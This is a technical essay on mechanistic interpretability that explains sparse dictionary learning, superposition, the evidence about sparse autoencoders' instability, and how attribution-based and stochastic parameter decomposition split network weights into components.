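# Parameter decomposition and the sparsity assumption in interpretability

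## Activations, weights and the two sparsity assumptions

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for taking a trained neural network apart. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a network's weights and activations to recover the algorithm it has learned. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes its activations from the weights and a particular input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to its runtime variables.

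Most researchers who decompose networks have split the activations, using methods called sparse dictionary learning. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights instead, using attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed later that year and an adversarial successor (VPD) in 2026. Both approaches assume sparsity, roughly that only a few of the parts matter on any one input. But the two assumptions differ, because one is about parts of activations and the other is about parts of the weights.

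### Matrices, directions and ablation

An activation is the vector (list of numbers) that a layer produces on a given input. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries for each token (a word or part of one). A weight matrix W turns one vector into another. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries, and the corresponding row of W holds the weights. The network applies a nonlinear function after many of its matrices. One such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of sublayer. Attention sublayers move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers consist of a matrix, a nonlinearity and another matrix.

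The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product u vᵀ of two vectors, and its effect on an activation a is

(u vᵀ) a = (v · a) u

The number v · a measures how far a points along v, and the output is u scaled by that number. The output of a rank-one matrix therefore always lies along u and depends only on the component of a along v. If a is at right angles to v, the output is zero.

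Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in more than one way. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, is the sum of a part that copies a vector's horizontal component and a part that copies its vertical component. It is also the sum of two parts that copy the components along the two diagonals. Both sums are equally valid, so identifying *the* parts of a matrix requires a further criterion.

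One possible criterion is whether the network's output changes when we ablate a part, which means scaling it down partially or all the way to zero. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They suppose that a single vector of weights, possibly spread over several layers, implements this knowledge. Deleting that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but not on other inputs.

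### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gave each feature (each property of the input that it represents) its own perpendicular direction could represent at most d features. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that overlap, which causes some interference between them.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent from four inputs in five, it kept four features, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five,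 with their directions forming a pentagon.

The pentagon code is worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each direction has length one and feature 1 is present alone, at strength 1. The reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along either neighbour, and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Subtracting 0.31 first removes the false positives too, but reduces the true reading to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they partly cancel, and each reads 0.19, which is below the 0.31 threshold. Feature 2, which sits between them and is absent, reads 0.62, so it is the only one with a positive output.

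The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found that their toy networks could compute in superposition, at least for simple functions such as the absolute value. However, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for some families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

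### Sparsity in the activations

If real networks work like the pentagon, each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large fixed set. This is the assumption of activation sparsity:

a ≈ Dz, where D has more columns than a has entries, and z has few nonzero entries

The columns of D are the directions, and D is the dictionary, which stays the same for all inputs. The vector z holds the coefficients for one input, which indicate which directions are in use and how strongly. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) express sparsity in terms of probability. Each feature's coefficient has a probability of at least S of being zero on a randomly drawn input.

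In this formula, D has more columns than a has entries, so infinitely many z can reproduce the same a, even if D is known. Requiring z to have few nonzero entries selects one of them. In practice, D is not known in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns D and z together. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on Pythia's activations, the code is z = ReLU(Ma + b) and the reconstruction is â = Mᵀz, so that Mᵀ plays the part of the dictionary. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

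‖a − â‖² + α‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a constant α that sets how strongly using many directions is penalized. This sum stands in for the number of nonzero coefficients (known as L0), which is the quantity of real interest but has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. Cunningham and colleagues also hold the directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients to match.

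*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder, which uses the same kind of network and penalty as an autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input, rather than to predict its own input. The trained transcoder is a much wider substitute for the sublayer, with few of its hidden units active at a time.

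The penalty in these losses favours sparse codes whether or not the network itself uses them. A successful sparse autoencoder therefore shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists sparse feature activations among the key assumptions of dictionary learning and warns that the assumption may not hold.

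### Sparsity in the weights

A network's weights, taken from all its matrices, form one long vector θ in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. The parameter sparsity assumption is that θ is a sum of vectors P₁, …, P_C, called parameter components, and that on any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, make "enough" precise through ablation. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x. Let g_c(x), the causal importance of component c, be a number from 0 to 1 that says how far the component resists ablation on that input. The assumption then has two lines:

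θ = P₁ + … + P_C

f(x; m₁P₁ + … + m_C P_C) ≈ f(x; θ) for every choice of m_c between g_c(x) and 1

together with the demand that g_c(x) be close to zero for most c. A component of importance 1 has to stay whole. A component of importance 0 can shrink to any fraction of itself, alone or in company. The words "every choice" exclude a cheat. Two components might cancel each other on some input, so that deleting both does no harm while deleting either one ruins the output. They would look idle under a test that only ever removed them as a pair.

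A full component takes as much memory as the network it comes from, so in practice SPD and VPD split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, and leave grouping them into components to a later step. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the methods look for structure in superposition. On text, each subcomponent gets a separate importance at every token position, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes.

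Treating θ as a single component trivially satisfies both conditions, because that component equals the full weights and one component is always enough. The components must therefore also be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask that each involve as little computational machinery as possible.

The same paper gives two reasons why a network can leave some of its weights unused, and both follow from the algebra above. Part of a matrix writes nothing if the directions it reads from are at right angles to the current activation. If it does write something, that output goes no further when it feeds a ReLU whose input is negative. These reasons explain how a weight can go unused, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they take for granted that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree.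 They argue that a network without this kind of modularity could not be decomposed into separable functional units.

The two assumptions look similar but constrain different sums. In a ≈ Dz, the few active columns of D add up to the activation, and the sum of all the columns is unconstrained. In parameter decomposition, all the components, including inactive ones, must add up to the weights. Sparsity here means how many components one can remove before the output changes.

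### Three claims under one word

Three things are sparse in the pentagon network. The features are rare, because the experimenters generated the data that way. The hidden activation is a sum of few directions, and the input uses few columns of the weight matrix W. These properties are easy to mistake for one because they occur together and each is usually called "sparsity". W has one column for each of the five features. Braun and colleagues split it into five rank-one matrices that keep one column each, so each matrix reads a single feature and writes a single direction of the pentagon. When only one feature is present, that feature's matrix can replace W with almost no effect on the output.

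The claim that the world's causes are sparse is about data. Elhage and colleagues argue for it by noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Data can be sparse without the network using that sparsity. When they removed the ReLU from their toy model and trained it on the same sparse data, it represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

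The claim that the network's code is sparse, expressed by a ≈ Dz, is about activations. It does not follow from the rarity of things in the world, and it does not imply that the network uses its weights sparsely. For example, suppose a layer passes the pentagon's two-dimensional activation on unchanged, with no ReLU afterwards. The activation is still an equally sparse sum of five directions. But a reading direction in two dimensions can be at right angles to at most one of those five, so every rank-one part of the layer, however one splits it, is active for at least four of the five features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits sparse autoencoders to the input and output of an MLP sublayer, and needs an extra term in the loss to make each output feature depend on only a few input features. That term would be unnecessary if sparse codes were enough to make the computation sparse.

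The claim that a network uses its weights sparsely is about computation, and it can hold even where the activations form a dense code. Mixture-of-experts models have this property by design, whatever the activations inside a block look like, because they send each input through only a few of many blocks of weights. Braun and colleagues likewise allow that a parameter component may act on a whole subspace of the activations, or on quantities that are not sparse.

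The two sparsity assumptions are separate claims, but they can still depend on each other. Each rank-one part of a weight matrix has a read direction and a write direction, and in the pentagon network the five write directions are exactly the overcomplete dictionary that a sparse autoencoder would be trained to find. Goodfire also presents parameter decomposition as implying a direct translation into activation space. This raises the question of whether parameter sparsity is better grounded than activation sparsity, because it concerns what the network does with its weights, or is the same assumption applied to weights instead of activations.

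## Why sparse activations came into doubt

Braun and colleagues proposed splitting the weights partly because of problems with sparse dictionary learning. The units it finds vary with its settings, its reconstructions contain errors, and it does not explain the geometry of the directions it finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reviews these and other objections. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, cite similar problems as their motive for extending SPD to transformers, and add that dictionary learning offers no clear definition of a feature.

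One could doubt that activations are sparse sums at all, or that each feature has a single direction, which is a claim about linearity. One could also accept both claims and doubt that training a sparse autoencoder finds the right directions. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this last objection.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A latent is one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder, together with its direction. Researchers choose the number of latents before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main series has eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

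The first experiment moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved it, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing like it. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this is not a serious problem, since one can always train a larger one.

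Researchers already knew that a broad latent can break into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for base64 text (binary data written as characters) that became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if each were a combination of them.

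To check, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

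### Composed and absorbed latents

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty for the compounds. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. The six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. A blue square produces the activation u + w, where u is the direction for blue and w the direction for square. A dictionary of the six directions reconstructs this with two active latents, each with coefficient 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each coloured shape, contains the direction (u + w)/√2. It needs only one active latent, with coefficient √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the nine compounds have the lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

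The same arithmetic can distort a dictionary without any extra latents when one feature implies another. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explain it with a latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Let u now be the direction for an initial L, and w the direction for whatever else is particular to "lion", so that every occurrence of "lion" produces u + w. The dictionary {u, w} needs two active latents to represent "lion", while {u, (u + w)/√2} needs only one and still represents every other L-word with u alone. Both dictionaries have the same number of latents and reconstruct perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its latent for an initial L no longer activates on "lion", so using that latent to detect L-words would miss exactly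 those that have their own latents.

Both examples count against using sparsity to choose between dictionaries, because the sparsest dictionary is not the one the network uses. They don't refute activation sparsity, since the activation in each is a sum of two directions, and they aren't evidence against linearity either. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. This is a fair defence of sparse autoencoders as tools, but accepting it means giving up the hope that they enumerate what a network uses.

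### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of an MLP sublayer in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each latent has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to. For each of these two kinds of direction, an algorithm paired the latents one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) of at least 0.7 in each.

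Only 42% of latents were shared between runs with different seeds. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any other run. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each had 30% in common. Many of the unshared latents had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only the write directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Deleting a set of unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable latents. The unstable latents also occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. This is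 possible because different sets of latents can span the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 20 of 100 features lay in the same plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. They do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. More training did not remove the instability, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

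The method of enforcing sparsity affects how much the runs disagree. Many recent autoencoders use TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients on each input and sets the rest to zero. On the same GPT-2 activations, with a little over 60 latents active, 10% of latents were unstable with TopK and 0.3% with the older penalty on the coefficients' absolute values. However, the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance with the older penalty, compared with 89% with TopK. Among TopK autoencoders, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% as k increased from 32 to 80. Paulo and Belrose saw the same two patterns in their own runs.

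Seed dependence thus comes mostly from the training objective, and a stricter limit on active latents reduces it. But a reproducible latent can still be wrong, because a method that combined features the same way in every run would pass the seed test. The penalty on absolute values gives the most stable latents, but it also favors a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

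### When a sparse code is unique

Theorists have asked under what conditions there is only one sparse code to find. Take the easy case, in which the dictionary D is known. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If D never sends a nonzero vector of that kind to zero, the two codes must be equal. The restricted isometry property, a standard condition in the theory of sparse recovery, is a quantitative version of this requirement:

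(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ below 1

In words, any small group of columns of D must be nearly perpendicular.

The pentagon network meets the bare requirement for k = 1 but fails it for k = 2. No two of its five directions are parallel, so an activation caused by one feature has only one single-feature explanation. But features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The sparsest explanation of that activation is therefore feature 2 alone, even though features 1 and 3 caused it.

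Learning the dictionary along with the codes takes stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the data determine a minimal set of features, even if their number is unknown. The conditions include a cap on the number of features in each data point and feature directions that are close to perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a result for the limit in which the probability that a given feature is absent approaches 1. In that limit, almost no input contains more than one feature, and the true directions are an optimal solution for an autoencoder with enough latents. They are the only optimal solution if it has exactly as many latents as there are features. The theorem also requires that no two directions form an acute angle, which limits a space of d dimensions to at most 2d directions, far fewer than superposition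 is supposed to allow.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. They then relax the restricted isometry property so that it has to hold only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. They prove that the codes are close to unique under this weaker condition, and report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it. Small changes to the TopK autoencoder, such as allowing negative coefficients so that one latent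 can represent both a direction and its opposite, improved both stability and reconstruction.

They also assume that, for each feature, two independently drawn inputs will sometimes share that feature and no other. The "lion" feature violates this assumption, because any two inputs that contain it also share the feature for an initial L. The absorbed dictionary can satisfy the assumption, because its "lion" latent is active without the latent for L. A uniqueness theorem of this kind may therefore guarantee that all runs agree on the absorbed latents. Nelson and colleagues accept the general point that agreement between runs is only a prerequisite for finding a network's true features.

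Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added up about 20 of them for each data point. To give the autoencoders the best chance, they used exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets it vary between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Two other designs did about as badly, yet all three explained roughly 67% of the variance. When the features had more realistic frequencies, spanning more than four orders of magnitude, TopK's recovery dropped to 43%. The other designs recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

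These data were sparse sums of directions by construction, so the failures came from the training. The result also shows that recovering the true directions is different from learning the same latents with each seed. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK almost equally stable across seeds, with 9.8% and 9.7% of latents unstable. But on Korznikov's data with equal frequencies, one method recovered nearly all the directions and the other almost none.

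### Sparse codes in untrained networks

Researchers often judge latents by whether a language model can explain them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For comparison, they tested the models' weights from before training and a control in which each token received new random noise every time it appeared.

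They then trained TopK autoencoders on all of these and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens. The random networks scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but their scores overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the control stayed near chance.

One possible reason is that multiplying an activation by a matrix leaves its sparse code unchanged. If an activation is x = Dz with z sparse, then Wx = (WD)z for any matrix W, trained or random, so only the dictionary changes. Since text is itself sparse, a random network may pass that sparsity on to its activations. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect dominates.

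The experiment undermines the inference that finding sparse, explainable latents shows that the network has learned to compute something. It does not count against sparsity or linearity, since it found sparse codes even in random networks. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They found that the variety of tokens activating each latent increased towards the later layers of trained networks, whereas latents in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens.

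Gerasimov and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they repeated their seed test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. A much smaller share of latents was stable, although explanation scores could still be high. Stability can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when explanation scores cannot, at least in the one model they tested.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Using activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with baselines whose read or write directions were either frozen at random values or kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. They report that the baselines scored 0.87 on explanations and 0.69 on finding latents that match known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. On editing one fact without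 disturbing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

The baseline with the cosine limit is only partly random. Training can freely set 36% of the squared length of a direction at cosine 0.8 from its start, so a dictionary of 73,728 such directions can still adapt substantially. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test. A high score on a benchmark where they come close to trained autoencoders is still poor evidence that training has found the network's own features.

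### Geometry, error and dense features

An autoencoder gives each latent one direction, which suits a feature that is present to some degree, but some features have more structure. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so the natural unit for this feature is a plane.

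An autoencoder can describe the circle of days in many ways. It can use four latents that point both ways along two perpendicular axes, or any rotation of those four. Seven latents, one for each day, give a sparser description. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that multidimensional concepts can have several valid bases, so we should expect autoencoders trained with different seeds to learn different latents. Treating the seven latents as a list of separate items also loses the order of the days, which is encoded in the angles between the latents' directions.

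The same is true of the Einstein latent, whose direction lies near those for physics, Germany and fame. Braun and colleagues, citing a 2024 argument by their co-author Jake Mendel, object that dictionary learning ignores this arrangement because it treats latents as units that can be studied in isolation. This is an objection to a strong form of linearity, in which each feature is one direction and the directions have no further structure. It doesn't apply to sparsity, since an activation could still be a sum of contributions from a few planes or larger subspaces.

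Reconstruction error could in principle be evidence against sparsity itself. Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.72 and their largest 1.14, with roughly 35 to 44 latents active throughout. The first doubling in size reduced the error by 18%, and the last by 6%. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the largest dictionary's reconstructions preserves 98% of the predictive performance that the model would lose if the activations were set to zero. This percentage makes the method look better than it is, because zeroing the activations destroys almost everything the model has computed about the text so far. Losing even a small share of that performance can therefore be noticeable.

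The remaining error might come from a dense part of the activations that no sparse code can capture, but it might equally come from poor training. Three of the four designs left about a third of the variance unexplained on Korznikov's artificial data, which contained nothing dense, so error of this size can occur even when activations are perfectly sparse.

Features that are active on most inputs would be a more direct counterexample. Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way most concepts in text are. An autoencoder can give a dense feature its own latent, but on nearly every input that latent then incurs the sparsity penalty or, with TopK, fills one of the k places. Frequent activity alone does not indicate a real dense feature. Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of their unshared latents were active more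 often than latents that appeared in every run.

### Activations as results

Many of these faults look repairable, and some of the repairs already work. Braun and colleagues' diagnosis would apply even to a sparse autoencoder without these faults. A dictionary describes activations, which are results of the computation. To understand the network's algorithm, one still has to find out how the latents in one layer produce those in the next, and nothing in the training loss keeps the connections between them few. Feature splitting adds more possible connections, so even a very simple transformation can end up with an enormous description. Increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 in each of two neighbouring layers multiplies the possible connections by more than 16,000, although the weights between the layers have not changed.

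They explain the geometry in the same way. They conjecture that the Einstein direction lies near the physics directions because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to any activation that points that way. The arrangement of the directions would then be a by-product of the computation, and one has to look for that computation in the weights. Their toy experiments do not test this conjecture on a language model.

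Transcoders and Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which work with activations, partly address this by including computation in the training loss. But their units are still latents with sparse coefficients, and the sparsity penalty can still be lower when one latent represents a compound than when separate latents represent its parts. Braun and colleagues instead describe their parameter components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm".

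## How attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition work

APD and SPD both use gradient descent to train a set of components from an already trained network, the target, without changing the target's weights. Neither needs labelled data, because the target's outputs serve as the correct answers. The methods differ in how they identify the components needed for each input. APD estimates which ones are needed from gradients, then keeps a fixed number of them. SPD trains a small network to predict whether each component is needed and checks the predictions with random ablations.

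### Components that sum to the weights

An APD component P_c has one entry for every weight in the target. The entries start out random, and the faithfulness loss pulls their sum towards the target's weight vector θ*:

L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ*_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

Here i runs over all the weights. Braun and colleagues keep the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, together as one extra component that is active on every input.

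Components may overlap, and their entries may be positive or negative, so a weight of 2 can be split into 3 in one component and −1 in another. This lets two mechanisms share neurons, but it also means that a correct sum is weak evidence that the network uses the components. Braun and colleagues give an extreme case in which all but one of the components are expert networks, each performing one of the target network's tasks by its own method. The last component is the target's weights minus the weights of all the experts. The components then sum exactly to the target, and each task needs only one expert, but the experts may work in entirely different ways from the target.

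The experts fail the condition that idle components can shrink in any combination, because adding half of the leftover component to an expert would generally ruin the expert's answer. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations even if each component is either whole or absent, and partial ablations make the number infinite. APD instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters.

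### Attributions and the top-k pass

The derivative ∂f_o/∂θ_i measures how fast output o changes as weight i changes. APD runs the target on an input x, computes these derivatives, and gives each component an attribution:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² ]

To compute a component's attribution, the method takes each output in turn, multiplies the output's derivative with respect to each weight by the component's entry for that weight, and adds up the products. The size of this sum is how much a straight-line extrapolation predicts the output would change if the component were removed. The method then squares the sums, averages the squares over all d outputs, and takes the square root. Squaring stops a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another. The target model's derivatives don't depend on the components, so one forward pass, plus one backward pass per output,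 is enough to compute the attributions of all components.

APD now picks the k components with the largest attributions, adds them together into a weight vector κ(x), and runs the network a second time with κ(x) in place of θ*. The minimality loss compares the two outputs:

L_minimality = D( f(x; θ*), f(x; κ(x)) )

D is a measure of difference, such as the mean squared error. A second backward pass updates the chosen components to reproduce the target's output more closely. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, said in *41*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that this update should make the chosen components more important on that input. A component that starts out slightly more important than the others on some kind of input therefore tends to specialize in it.

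The researcher sets the number of active components through k, and the minimality loss, despite its name, has no term that counts them. Braun and colleagues apply k as an average across a batch of inputs, as BatchTopK autoencoders do. For the pentagon network they set k to 0.211, which allowed 432 component activations across a batch of 2,048 inputs. A value below 1 makes sense because each of the five features was present with probability 0.05, so about 77% of inputs contained none of them.

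Two sets of weights can give the same output through different computations, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues also made the second pass match some of the target's hidden activations. Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, because theories of computation in superposition predict that inactive components add a little noise to the hidden activations, which the nonlinearities then remove. They consider finding the right balance an open problem. They also tried replacing the fixed k with a penalty on the attributions, similar to the penalty on coefficients in early sparse autoencoders, but it worked less well for reasons they did not identify.

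The losses also do not count how many components the network uses over the whole dataset. Filan raised this with Sharkey, imagining a decomposition that uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another. Each input uses three, so a method that looks at one input at a time does not penalise this, even if three components could have served both. Sharkey replied that fewer in total is better, and that averaging updates over many inputs should favour sharing. Filan could not see which gradient would cause this sharing. They settled on the explanation that if the target network uses the same machinery on both inputs, training pulls both sets of components towards that machinery until they merge. Sharing then depends on the target having such machinery, and Sharkey was undecided about whether networks outside toy models have a true decomposition.

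### The penalty on rank

APD's remaining loss discourages a single component from equalling the whole target by penalising rank, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to a given matrix. The ideal penalty would be the total rank of all the matrices in the active components. Apollo Research, where the APD team worked, presents this total as a stand-in for description length. But rank, like L0, has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

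Singular values provide a smooth substitute. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are perpendicular to each other and whose write directions are too. The singular values are the sizes of these pieces, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. APD's simplicity loss adds up their p-th powers:

L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m (λ_c,l,m)^p

The switch s_c(x) is 1 if the top-k step selected component c and 0 otherwise, and λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of that component's matrix in layer l. The sum over m is the p-th power of the matrix's Schatten p-norm. Braun and colleagues set p to 0.9 or 1.

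This lowers rank because the penalty is smaller for a rank-one matrix than for a rank-two matrix with the same sum of squared entries. With p = 0.9, a matrix with two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1, has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of √2 has a penalty of about 1.37.

The penalty also falls when the singular values shrink. Scaling a component down by a tenth cuts its penalty by about 9% and leaves its rank unchanged, so the simplicity loss conflicts with the faithfulness loss. Because rank is defined one matrix at a time, a computation that spans two layers can also have a higher total rank than the same computation inside one layer. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how the architecture divides the computation.

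The full loss is a weighted sum:

L_APD = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

Across their toy models, β ranged from 1 to 10 and α from 0.7 to 20.

### Why APD did not scale

Bushnaq and colleagues designed SPD to fix three problems with APD: it uses a lot of memory, it is sensitive to hyperparameters (especially k), and it relies on attributions.

Each component takes as much memory as the target model, so if the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights N, storage would grow as N². Braun and colleagues acknowledged this worst case but pointed out that dictionary learning is also resource-intensive if it requires training a dictionary for every layer and then working out the connections between them.

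Choosing k is hard even when the researcher knows exactly what the data contain. In one toy task, each of 100 input features was present 1% of the time, so inputs contained one feature on average and the natural choice was k = 1. But the number of features varies by chance, so some batches contained more features than APD could select components for, and more components ended up handling two features each. Raising k to 1.28 nearly always allowed enough components, but the spare ones led APD to spread the computation for some features over several components. In a language model, the number of active mechanisms is unknown, so researchers don't even have a starting value for k.

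The two papers differ slightly on which settings APD is most sensitive to. Braun and colleagues found that the loss coefficients mattered more than k, while Bushnaq and colleagues, who include two of the same lead researchers, single out k as the most sensitive setting. Either way, APD needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues also found that the errors with k = 1.28 almost disappeared in a two-layer model when they limited each component to rank one in each layer. Such a component cannot fully carry out two features' computations.

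Attributions can misestimate the effect of an ablation because a derivative describes a very small change, and an ablation is a large one. Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs ReLU(w − 1). Let w be 0.9, the sum of two components, 1.5 and −0.6. The output is 0, and it stays 0 if w changes slightly, so the derivative is zero and both components have an attribution of zero. But deleting the −0.6 component raises w to 1.5 and the output to 0.5. Attention has a similar problem. When nearly all of a token's attention is on one other token, small changes in the weights have almost no effect, although large ones might.

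If the attributions pick the wrong components, the minimality loss trains those components to perform the computation. The components left out receive no gradient from that pass, so it cannot adjust them to correct the mistake.

### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD uses rank-one matrices u_c v_cᵀ, called subcomponents. It trains the C subcomponents of each weight matrix W to add up to W, using the same faithfulness loss as APD, averaged over the weights. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. Because every subcomponent has the lowest possible rank and lies in one layer, SPD has no simplicity loss, and its subcomponents do not shrink the way APD's components do.

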